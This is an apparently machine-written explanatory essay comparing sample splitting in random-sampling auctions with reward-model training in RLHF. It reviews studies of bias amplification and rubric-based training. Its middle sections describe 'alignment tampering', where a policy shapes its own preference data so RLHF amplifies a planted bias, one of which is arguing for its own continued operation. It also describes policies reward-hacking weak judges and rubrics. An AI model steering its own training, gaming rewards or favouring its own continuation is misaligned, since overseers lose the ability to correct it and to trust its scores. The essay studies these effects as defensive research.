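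Cross-fitting in causal inference requires independent observations, but these guarantees for the random-sampling auction hold for any pattern of bids, because the only randomness the proofs need comes from the seller's own coin flips. Sellers who assume more about the bids can use very little data. Fu, Immorlica and colleagues (2018), in *Randomization beats Second Price as a Prior-Independent Auction*, discuss a seller who has one buyer and a single value sampled from the same distribution as the buyer's. Under a standard condition on that distribution, using the sampled value as the price earns at least half of the best possible revenue. Fu and colleagues show that sometimes raising or lowering that price at random does slightly better.

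The auction can also be awkward to run. *Dynamic Posted-Price Mechanisms for the Blockchain Transaction Fee Market* (2021) discusses a proposal to use it for blockchain transaction fees, which would require the blockchain to store every bid, including the losing ones.

### Different prices for the same thing

The random-sampling auction can treat people unequally. Suppose a fourth person, Dev, values the film at $6 and is placed in one half with Cara, with Ann and Ben in the other. The best price for Dev and Cara's bids is $4, so Ann and Ben pay $4. The best price for Ann and Ben's bids is $10, so Dev gets nothing, although he would have paid more than they did.

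An auction is *envy-free* if no bidder would prefer another bidder's outcome. With unlimited copies, this means everyone faces the same price and everyone who bid above it gets a copy. Goldberg and Hartline prove in *Envy-Free Auctions for Digital Goods* (2003) that no auction can always be truthful, competitive and envy-free.

The conflict arises because a single price links all the bidders. Suppose the price is $4 and Ann raises her bid from $10 to $1,000. In a truthful auction, her price can't change as a result, so if everyone faces the same price, no one else's can either. The same argument applies to every other bidder above $4, so the seller can't use the size of the high bids to judge whether $4 is too low. Goldberg and Hartline show that the worst-case loss therefore grows with the number of bidders. They give an auction that is both truthful and envy-free, but with a million bidders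 it guarantees only about a fortieth of the benchmark.

Sellers can get much closer if they accept a small chance of failure. In one of Goldberg and Hartline's methods, the seller works out, for each bidder, the best single-price revenue from everyone else's bids. The seller then rounds each figure down to a point on a scale that has a random starting point and where each point is, say, twice the one before. In a large sale, removing one bidder hardly changes the revenue, so all the figures nearly always round to the same number. The seller then splits that amount equally among the largest group of bidders who can each afford their share, so everyone faces the same price.

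This version is always truthful but occasionally produces two prices. If the seller instead includes every bid in one shared revenue figure, there is always a single price, but occasionally someone could gain by lying. When the best sale has 1,000 buyers, by Goldberg and Hartline's formulas, either version has at most about a 0.14% chance of failure, and its expected revenue is at least 72% of the best single-price revenue.

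The version with the shared figure uses no split. It relies on one bid rarely changing the rounded number, much as a statistician can rely on a stable model. Barthe and colleagues describe a similar use of *differential privacy*, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. The technique was meant to protect privacy, but it also leaves people with little to gain from misreporting.

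### Bidders who work together

Every guarantee so far has assumed that bidders act alone. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that each will bid $4 in the random-sampling auction. All three bids are now $4, so whenever both halves contain someone, everyone pays $4. Ann and Ben's combined expected gain rises from $3 to $9, and the seller's expected revenue falls from $12 to $9. Their extra gain all comes from the splits that put them in different halves, where each one's bid helps set the other's price. This is consistent with the truthfulness proof, because each benefits only from the other's lie.

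One response is to require only that no group can lie to help some of its members without hurting others in the group. Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, argue that this is too weak, because the members who gain can compensate those who lose. In their example, a service costs $100, split equally among whoever receives it. It is worth 99 cents to one person, $1 to each of 98 others and $100 to the last. If everyone is honest, splitting the cost among all 100 people charges the first person a cent too much. No smaller group can afford the service except the last person alone, who pays the full $100. If the first person instead claims a value of $1, everyone is served and pays $1. The first person loses a cent and the last gains $99, so a small bribe from the last person to the first would leave them both better off.

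Goldberg and Hartline therefore ask for auctions in which no group of up to t people can increase its combined gain by lying. They prove that, even when t is only 2, the seller has to set each person's price without using anyone's bid. If no pair can gain by lying, Ben can't gain more from a change in Ann's bid than Ann loses. The proof breaks the change into k small steps and shows that Ben's total gain is at most a fixed amount divided by k. Since k can be arbitrarily large, Ben can't gain anything, and Ann's bid can't affect his outcome. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* similarly concludes that a buyer with several suppliers has to offer a fixed price per unit if the suppliers can trade both money and goods among themselves.

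A seller who can't use any bids may lose a lot of money. Suppose the film is worth the same amount to everyone, somewhere between $1 and $1,000. One honest bid would reveal the right price, but this seller has to guess. Goldberg and Hartline show that, for some sets of bids, such a seller can expect at most about a seventh of the best single-price revenue.

Again, the seller can do better by accepting a small chance of failure. Goldberg and Hartline suggest that the seller list possible prices and count how many people bid at least each one. The seller rounds these counts down to points on a random scale, then picks the price that would bring in the most money according to the rounded counts. A group of t people can change a count by at most t, which is usually too little to change the rounded count. Suppose 1,000 people bid at least a certain price and each point on the scale is double the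 one before. Five colluders then have about a 1.4% chance of being able to change the rounded count for that price.

If the seller considers only prices with at least ℓ buyers by the rounded counts, the chance that a group of t buyers can profit from lying is at most proportional to t/ℓ. A larger ℓ gives more protection, but the seller may miss a better price that has fewer buyers. The method also requires the colluders to be a small share of the buyers. That might not hold in AI training, where a policy's samples could be more like bidders who all have the same owner.

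## The case that a split cannot separate a policy from itself

Splitting a policy's samples keeps each sample from influencing the reward model that scores it, but both halves still share the policy's habits, and a reward model fitted to either half can learn to reward those habits. This objection is inferred from research on how RLHF amplifies biases, which measures the biases but doesn't test cross-fitting.

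### The same habit in both halves

Suppose some of a policy's answers have a feature F, such as a stock opening phrase, and graders choose an answer with F over one without it 80% of the time. A developer splits 200 such comparisons evenly into two halves and fits a reward model to each, using only whether an answer has F as input. Each half's estimate of the win rate has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between two answers is the log-odds of winning, so an 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If one half contains 76 wins and the other 84, the estimated gaps are 1.15 and 1.66, so both reward models score answers with F higher, by different amounts.

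In a half with 80 wins, leaving out one winning comparison changes the win rate from 80/100 to 79/99 and lowers the gap by about 0.01. A split removes this own-sample influence, but almost all of the 1.39 gap remains. A more flexible reward model might memorise individual comparisons, which would give a split more to remove, but the gap would still be there. Collecting more data doesn't help either. With 10,000 comparisons in each half, the standard error falls to 0.004, which makes it more certain that both reward models will give F a bonus.

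More comparisons of this kind also cannot settle whether graders like F itself or whether the policy's better answers merely happen to have it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size.

The policy's samples are a little like the colluding bidders in the random-sampling auction, though this comparison is an inference. Ann's low bid lowered Ben's price when they landed in different halves, and a winning answer with F in one half similarly raises the scores of answers with F in the other. Unlike the bidders, the samples don't need to agree on a plan, because they share the habits of the policy that produced them. Goldberg and Hartline proved that only a price set without using anyone's bid fully prevents collusion. The nearest equivalent in AI training would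 be a reward model built without any of the policy's outputs.

### How a score gap changes the policy

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the standard formula for the policy that best balances the reward against the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model:

π_new(y) = π_old(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Here π_old(y) is the starting probability of answer y, r(y) is its score, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reward model's score depends only on F, a gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of F by 4^(1/λ). If 20% of answers have F at the start, training raises the share to 50% when λ is 1, to 80% when λ is 0.5, and to more than 98% when λ is 0.25. With λ at 0.5, the reward model from the half with 76 wins would raise the share to 71%, and the one from the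 half with 84 wins would raise it to 87%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but its mathematics applies to any trait. Training makes a trait more common exactly when e^(r(y)/λ) is higher on average for the starting policy's answers with the trait than for those without it. When training pressure is weak, only the difference in average scores matters. Whether that difference favours the trait depends on the *mixed pairs*, which compare an answer that has the trait with one that doesn't. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences, the average log-odds over these pairs determines whether it does.

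A trait can therefore win most mixed pairs and still become rarer. Suppose it wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest. It wins about 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so light training would make it rarer. The feature-F example avoids this by assuming an 80% chance of winning in every mixed pair.

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data, so the amplification they describe doesn't come from sampling noise, which is the problem a split addresses. They also checked the theory on public reward models. For each prompt that expressed a false belief, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they generated several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one,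 agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. They had sorted the prompts using answers from a different model, so a tendency to reward agreement can extend well beyond one policy's samples.

### A policy built to carry a bias

Hahm and colleagues tested what happens when a bias correlates with quality. They call it *alignment tampering* when a model in training influences the preference data so that RLHF reinforces an unwanted behaviour. This can happen even if the model does not detect that it is being trained.

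Their main experiment used a harmless bias toward mentioning the word "AI". They had GPT-4.1-mini write two kinds of answer to prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations. One kind was accurate and safe but mentioned AI in every sentence after the first. The other didn't mention AI and was deliberately bad, telling the user to do harmful things without any warning.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in two stages. The first taught it to give the good "AI" answers when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", and the bad answers otherwise. The second taught it to give both kinds equally often when the phrase appeared. The finished policy mentioned AI in 42.4% of its answers when the prompt contained the phrase and 11.8% when it did not.

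The preference data came from four sampled answers to each of 5,120 prompts, which GPT-4.1 ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair. Only the better answer mentioned AI in 41.21% of pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.12%. When just one answer mentioned AI, it therefore won 99.7% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 5.8, compared with 1.39 for feature F. Using only the best and worst of four answers probably exaggerates the difference.

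GPT-4.1 did not favour the word "AI" itself, since it chose the answer without the word 79.4% of the time when comparing otherwise similar answers. Twenty human participants showed much the same pattern as GPT-4.1's rankings. They picked the best and worst answers to about 1,000 prompts, and only the best answer mentioned AI in 36.05% of cases, while only the worst did in 1.31%.

Hahm and colleagues trained the policy on these preferences using *PPO*, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and *DPO*, which trains directly on the comparisons. Both methods raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19.4% to 100%. They also tried *best-of-N sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged but generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Going from one answer to 16 raised the share from 20% to 60%. GPT-4.1 also judged the answers to be better as mentions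 of AI became more common. In a version based on Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-N sampling raised the share from 24.4% to 78.2%. The same method amplified all nine of the other biases they tried, which included promoting Tesla, praising militarism and arguing for the AI's own continued operation.

One of their checks is close to a sample split. They took 1,000 prompts that the reward model hadn't been trained on and had GPT-4.1-mini write two similar answers to each, one with "AI" and one without. The reward model scored the "AI" version higher 76.9% of the time. None of these answers had been used to build the reward model, so own-sample influence was zero, but the bonus for "AI" remained. The DPO result is less informative about splitting because DPO trains on the same pairs that supply the preferences, so own-sample influence could have contributed to the rise.

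### Reward models that the policy had no part in building

The most important result for splitting used four reward models from other developers. These models were built without the policy's outputs, so they were more independent of the policy than splitting its samples into folds could make them. Hahm and colleagues confirmed on the matched pairs that the models had no bias towards "AI", then used them for best-of-N sampling. The share of answers mentioning AI still rose as N grew.

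| Reward model | Matched pairs in which the "AI" version scored higher | Average score of the policy's "AI" answers | Average score of its other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's samples | 76.9% | 6.57 | −1.91 |
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

Scores in different rows are on different scales. The outside models penalized "AI" when answers were otherwise similar, but this policy's answers without "AI" were often harmful, and that difference in quality outweighed the penalty.

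In this result, the bias grows even with an outside reward model, where there is no shared-source influence, because of the answers available to choose from. Shared-source influence is therefore only part of the problem. The comparison with auctions also fails here, because a fixed standard that rewards quality will still favour any trait that comes with quality, whereas a fixed price leaves colluding bidders with nothing to gain from lying.

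Using several outside judges may not add much independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the errors of ten AI judges, made from five models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By the usual formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5. Three more accurate judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar figure, 2.18, for a panel of nine.

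A policy can learn to exploit such shared errors during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on the average judgement of four models, one of which was the policy itself. The policy still learned to hack the reward, using strategies that worked across the judges.

### When the bias grows and when it doesn't

Hahm and colleagues varied the link between "AI" and quality and found that some difference in quality was necessary to amplify the bias, though a small one was enough. When the "AI" answers were only slightly better than the others, best-of-N sampling with 16 answers raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share didn't rise. In that case the preference data leaned slightly against "AI", which appeared only in the better answer in 5.74% of pairs and only in the worse one in 9.21%.

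The trigger phrase wasn't necessary. Another policy was trained to mix good answers with "AI" and bad answers without it on all prompts, and best-of-N sampling raised the share of "AI" answers from 45.4% to 97.2%.

They also tested whether biased preference data could affect a policy without the bias. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations and checked that, under an unbiased reward model, picking from more answers did not make mentions of "AI" more common. They then trained both with reward models built from the tampering policy's data. By the time each model's answers were judged best, the share mentioning AI had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama.

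These rises are much smaller than those in the main experiment, although the models and training differ too much for an exact comparison. They show that a bias can also spread through the reward model alone. The clean policies had contributed nothing to the preference data, so keeping a policy's own outputs out of the standard isn't enough if the outputs that replace them have the same bias.

Very little biased data may be needed for best-of-N sampling to amplify a bias. Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs in which only the better answer mentioned AI into ordinary preference data. When these pairs made up 5% of the mixture, best-of-N sampling amplified the bias about as much as it did with the original data. A random split wouldn't dilute such pairs. If they make up 5% of 5,000 comparisons, each half will contain about 125 of them, which is still 5%.

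### Remedies and their costs

None of the remedies that Hahm and colleagues tried removed the bias without giving up some of the improvement in quality. One was to keep collecting preferences as the policy changed. Over five rounds, they sampled answers from the best policy so far, added the new comparisons to the old ones, fitted a new reward model and trained the original policy again. The bias grew just as fast in the second and third rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth, but quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

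The preference data help to explain the delay. After the first round, nearly every new answer mentioned AI, so most new comparisons were between two answers that used the word and could not show whether it deserved a bonus. The share of pairs with "AI" only in the better answer fell from 41.21% to 16.88%. But the data set had tripled in size, so by these figures the number of such pairs rose from about 2,100 to 2,600. When only one answer in a pair mentioned AI, that answer was still nearly always preferred, so the new data diluted the misleading comparisons without contradicting them.

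Hahm and colleagues also tried three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. InfoRM is meant to discard information in an answer that doesn't help predict the preference. RRM adds artificial comparisons in which the losing answer comes from a different prompt. WARM averages the weights of several reward models trained with different settings. The table shows results under PPO. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 judged the new policy's answers better than the original policy's, with ties counting as half.

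| Reward model | Matched pairs in which the "AI" version scored higher | Highest share of answers mentioning AI | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| RRM | 62.6% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WARM | 96.8% | 1.00 | above 0.9 |

WARM is the closest of the three to combining reward models fitted to different folds, though its models differed in training settings, not data. The averaged model favoured "AI" in 96.8% of matched pairs, compared with 76.9% for the ordinary reward model. This fits a proof by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that averaging many reward models brings training closer to the ideal if their errors are unbiased, but not if they share an error. Averaging across folds would presumably also reduce the noise but keep the bonus for F.

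Another option is to penalise the bias directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a trait more common. In the feature-F example, this penalty is 1.39 points off every answer with F. To apply it, the developer has to know what F is and detect it reliably. If answers with F win because they are better, the penalty also cancels the reward for being better.

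A penalty can also reduce one problem while creating another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but they were also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

The problem may be easier to detect than to fix. The tampering policy's answers fall into two groups, one good and one bad, so Hahm and colleagues looked for prompts whose answers separated into clusters with different scores. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", the actual trigger. But only 44% of the flagged prompts contained it, and the test missed 44% of all prompts containing it.

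### The reply from supporters of splitting

A supporter of splitting can answer that it was never meant to remove a real quality difference that accompanies a bias. The "AI" answers were better than answers telling people to do harmful things, and the outside reward models were right to score them higher. As with the unrecorded tedium of the MTurk jobs, cross-fitting doesn't remove this difference, but it still removes a separate error. Hahm and colleagues never compared a cross-fitted reward model with an ordinary one, so the experiments don't show how large that error is in RLHF.

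They also built the link between "AI" and quality on purpose, and say it is an open question whether alignment tampering arises in normal training. Their policy was an extreme case because it had learned few good answers without "AI". Best-of-N sampling can only choose from what the policy produces, so even with a perfect standard it would often have had to pick an "AI" answer. An ordinary policy would usually produce better alternatives.

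Milder versions occur without anyone planning them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI traced much of this to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the data sets it checked, that reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned these creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality, and answers that mentioned the creatures ended up in the training data for a later model. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data, whereas a random split would have left them in both halves.

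The reply is right about what a split is for, but it offers developers no remedy for the larger effect in these experiments. Hahm and colleagues suggest separating quality from the bias when generating answers, labelling them or training on them. Developers could try to do this by adding matched pairs to the preference data, though the paper didn't test that. GPT-4.1 usually chose the version without "AI" in such pairs, so they would provide evidence against the word that is missing from the policy's own samples. The policy would also have to learn to give good answers without the word, because the bias still grew with outside reward models that already scored matched pairs that way.

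## The case for letting the standard follow the policy

A developer worried by the "AI" experiments could keep the policy's outputs out of the reward model's training data. But training changes what the policy writes, and the reward model may be least accurate on kinds of answer missing from that data. On this view, developers should keep rebuilding the standard from the policy's latest outputs to address this.

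### How a reward model goes stale

Suppose a summary's quality depends only on its length, and a summary of x words has a quality score of 10 − (x − 150)²/1000, which peaks at 150 words. The starting policy writes summaries of 50 to 100 words, evenly spread, and a developer fits a straight line to their scores as the reward model. Quality rises from 0 to 7.5 over this range, so the line adds 0.15 points per word. The policy then learns to write longer summaries, of 200 to 250 words. Quality now falls by 0.15 points per word on average, but the reward model still adds 0.15.

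Splitting the original summaries into two folds would produce two nearly identical lines, both with the wrong slope for the new summaries. Refitting the line to the policy's current summaries would reverse the slope and push the policy back towards 150 words.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the general argument that when a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, its best fit depends on the outputs used to fit it. Once the policy changes, the old fit is usually no longer the best one, and training may miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data. Statisticians call this *covariate shift* under misspecification, because the inputs have changed and the model was never exactly right. A more flexible reward model could represent the curve in the example, but it would still have no data on 225-word summaries.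 Training the policy also violates cross-fitting's assumption that all observations come from one distribution.

### Iterated training

The usual response is to repeat RLHF in rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) breaks each round into these steps.

1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Collect a preference between the two.
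3. Either add the new comparisons to those from earlier rounds or use only some of the data.
4. Fit a new reward model, and possibly combine it with earlier ones.
5. Train a policy against the result, starting from the original model, the last round's policy or a point in between.

The experiments tested the options on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers and also supplied the gold score. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models used to train it had 70 or 160 million. Each of the four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 instructions.

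In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. When the policy restarted from the original model each round, the gold score in round four stayed positive at similar distances, however the researchers combined the comparisons. Keeping all comparisons from every round worked best. But gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design.

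Keeping all the comparisons probably helped partly because the reward model had four times as much data by round four. The version that kept only the latest comparisons is a better test of whether fresh data helps, because its reward model had no more data than in round one. That data came from a policy that had already changed, and it was enough to avoid the collapse.

Training a new reward model did not reliably repair a damaged policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. When rounds started partway between the old and new policies, the average score improved steadily, but the worst runs did not recover.

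Another limitation of the simulation is that the same model provided the labels and the gold score, so if it overrated some habit of the policy, that habit would inflate the gold score too. The simulation therefore can't show whether fresh comparisons remove a bias like the one Hahm and colleagues planted, which slowed but persisted over five rounds.

### Updating the reward model at every step

Collecting new preferences every round is slow. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a method that updates the reward model after every policy update without new labels. An ordinary reward model uses only the text of an answer, but R2M also uses the policy's *hidden states*, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes the text.

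At each step, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the scores. R2M then treats the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as if a person had preferred it to the lowest-scoring one. It uses these pairs to update the reward model's final scoring layer and the component that takes the hidden states as input, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen. An extra term in the update spreads out the scores when a prompt's answers all score about the same.

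The table gives win rates for models trained with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The first two columns come from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers and the score adjusts for answer length. The last column is for summaries of Reddit posts.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3-8B | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
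| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The reward model's accuracy on separate test comparisons also rose, from 72.3% for the frozen version to 77.4% after training with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. Huang and colleagues argue that the reward model can improve by learning from its own rankings because the hidden states contain information about human preferences that the ordinary reward model misses. When they replaced the hidden states with random noise, the Llama win rate fell to 25.4%, below the result with a frozen reward model.

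In the middle row, the reward model was updated without that information, by learning from its own rankings, and on summaries it did considerably worse than one that never changed. If a reward model already overrates a stock phrase, its highest-scoring answers will tend to contain the phrase, and training on those rankings could strengthen the mistake. R2M labels its pairs the same way, so good average results don't rule out this problem for particular habits.

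### Rubrics that change during training

Some developers replace the reward model with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. A judge model checks an answer against each criterion, and the answer's score is roughly the weighted share of criteria it meets. A fixed rubric can become less useful as the policy changes. The policy may learn to satisfy every criterion, so that the scores no longer separate good answers from bad ones, or it may develop a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

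In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) train a model to search the web and write research reports, and they rewrite its rubrics during training. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses web search results to write some permanent criteria for each prompt. Each training step then works as follows.

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt.
2. GPT-4.1 reads all of them, including the search results behind them, along with the existing criteria. It adds criteria for strengths and faults that the rubric doesn't yet cover.
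3. GPT-4.1-mini scores the same answers on the permanent and added criteria, and the policy trains on the scores.
4. The system deletes any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It keeps a limited number of the others, choosing those with the widest spread of scores.

In a small demonstration, a policy was trained on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that lets a model look up documents. The starting rubric required only that the answer mention the first paper on the technique. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code, which the fixed rubric didn't penalise. The evolving rubric gained a criterion against irrelevant code, and such answers became less common.

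The full model averaged 65.6 on four research benchmarks, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning and ahead of the best earlier open model's 50.0. Removing the evolving criteria lowered scores by up to two points in a separate comparison, so the permanent criteria probably account for most of the improvement. The method also worked when Qwen3-8B, the policy's starting model, wrote the rubrics and judged the answers. After 1,000 steps, this version averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the version using the GPT models.

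The design lets an answer directly influence its own score. Suppose eight answers each meet two of four equally weighted criteria, so all score 0.5. Only one answer cites a certain medical trial, and GPT-4.1 adds a criterion of the same weight for citing it. That answer's score rises to 3/5, or 0.6, and the others fall to 2/5, or 0.4. If the trial is important, the bonus rewards a useful discovery, which is the method's purpose, but the policy learns to cite the trial even if it is irrelevant. The evolving rubrics got a perfect score in a fact check of the criteria that stated specific facts, so false criteria are less of a worry, but a true fact can still be irrelevant.

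*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by hiding the answers from the rubric writer. The policy and the rubric writer are two sets of adjustments to the same underlying model. For each question, the policy writes several answers, and the rubric writer produces several rubrics from the question alone. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer on every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score. The policy and the rubric writer then learn from the results.

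The rubric writer earns more reward when its criteria distinguish between the answers, cover different qualities, resemble a rubric written in advance and help the policy revise its answers. A variant removes the rubrics written in advance, so the rubric writer has no outside reference. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The first two columns give the average share of available points earned on medical questions, and the last gives the share of instructions for which the model met every constraint.

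| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 56.0% | 47.8% |
| Fixed rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| EvoRubrics without an outside anchor | 34.0% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

HealthBench supplied the training questions, so the other columns test whether the gains carry over. Without the anchor, the gains did not carry over, and the policy ended up worse on both than it was before training. A rubric writer that never changed beat the fixed rubrics but did worse than the full method, which suggests that adaptation itself helped. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used the same judge for training and evaluation, so the policy may have partly learned that judge's preferences. They also warn that a policy and a rubric writer built from the same model could amplify each other's biases.

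### How policies exploit fixed rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used fixed rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. They compared the training judge's decisions with those of three stronger models. At each checkpoint, they measured what share of the criteria the policy had just started to get credit for were rejected by all three stronger judges.

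With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. One common mistake was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Using a better judge did not fix every problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding.

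These failures only partly support rewriting rubrics. A rubric writer that sees the policy's current answers can add a missing penalty, as in the Python example. But if the judge gives credit for half-met criteria, it can make the same mistake with new criteria.

### Hiding random criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) changes the standard during training without using the policy's answers to rewrite it. At each step, it hides a random share of a rubric's criteria, leaving at least three, and rewards the policy only on those that remain. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria because its training algorithm, GRPO, compares those answers with each other.

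The idea is to make it less reliable for the policy to exploit any one criterion. Let f be the chance of hiding each criterion, w_k the weight of criterion k and δ_k the gap between an answer's result on it and the group's average. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, the answer's lead over the group has

mean = (1 − f) Σ w_k δ_k

variance = f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_k².

Suppose one answer leads by 1 point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 points on each of ten. If f is 0.5, both have an average lead of 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the first answer but only 0.16 for the second, so the policy gets a steadier signal from small leads on many criteria than from a large lead on one. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

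To measure reward hacking, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the policy's answers to separate benchmark questions every 20 steps. Sonnet's score served as the gold score. Without dropout, Qwen3-8B's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. A constant difference in strictness couldn't explain the growth, because it would leave the gap unchanged.

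Hiding about half the criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400–600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The average gap between the judges fell from 40.3 to 38.4 points on medical questions and from 37.2 to 29.5 on science questions. Peak scores on medical questions were similar with and without hiding criteria, so the main benefit for those questions was a slower decline. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 without. Hiding 60% of the criteria on medical questions was slightly worse than hiding none.

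Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Block Dropout, a variant that groups similar criteria and hides them together, raised gold scores further.

Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria that most divide the policy's current answers. Its gold score on medical questions was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% without any intervention. DR Tulu and EvoRubrics also favour such criteria. They change the content of the criteria as well, so this result doesn't show that they fail, but they could still favour a criterion that divides the answers because some of them exploit it.

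### When older standards and older data work

A standard can stay accurate for some time as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge calibrated in advance, so that its scores matched the probability that an answer was correct, and checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key. The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout 100 training steps, with no sign of growing reward hacking. The run was short, and open-ended writing may be harder to judge than these questions, which had definite answers. Still, this result and the steady error rate of GPT-OSS-120B suggest that an accurate judge needs less updating.

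Fresh outputs aren't always the best training data either. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared training on a model's own samples with training on an existing collection of answers. They used DPO for both and labelled both sets with the same preference model. Llama-3's win rate rose by 9.5 points with its own samples and 3.1 with the existing answers, while Zephyr's rose by 5.6 points with its own samples and 12.7 with the existing answers. After one round of training on the existing answers, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own samples, compared with 3.0 from a second round of existing answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples and later benefits from high-quality ones. DPO has no separate reward model, so this is only indirect evidence about how to refresh one.

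### Using fresh data without own-sample influence

The case for letting the standard follow the policy is strongest when the policy has changed a lot and the standard is inaccurate on the policy's new outputs. But the standard can follow the policy without letting an output affect its own score, and most of these methods already avoid or limit that effect.

| Method | Policy outputs used to change the standard | Can an output affect its own score? |
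|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF, as Wolf and colleagues ran it | Answers from the previous round's policy | No, because the comparisons and the training use different prompts |
| R2M | Answers the reward model has already scored | Not through the update, though its hidden states are part of the input |
| DR Tulu | The same answers it is about to score | Yes |
| EvoRubrics | Answers from earlier steps | No |
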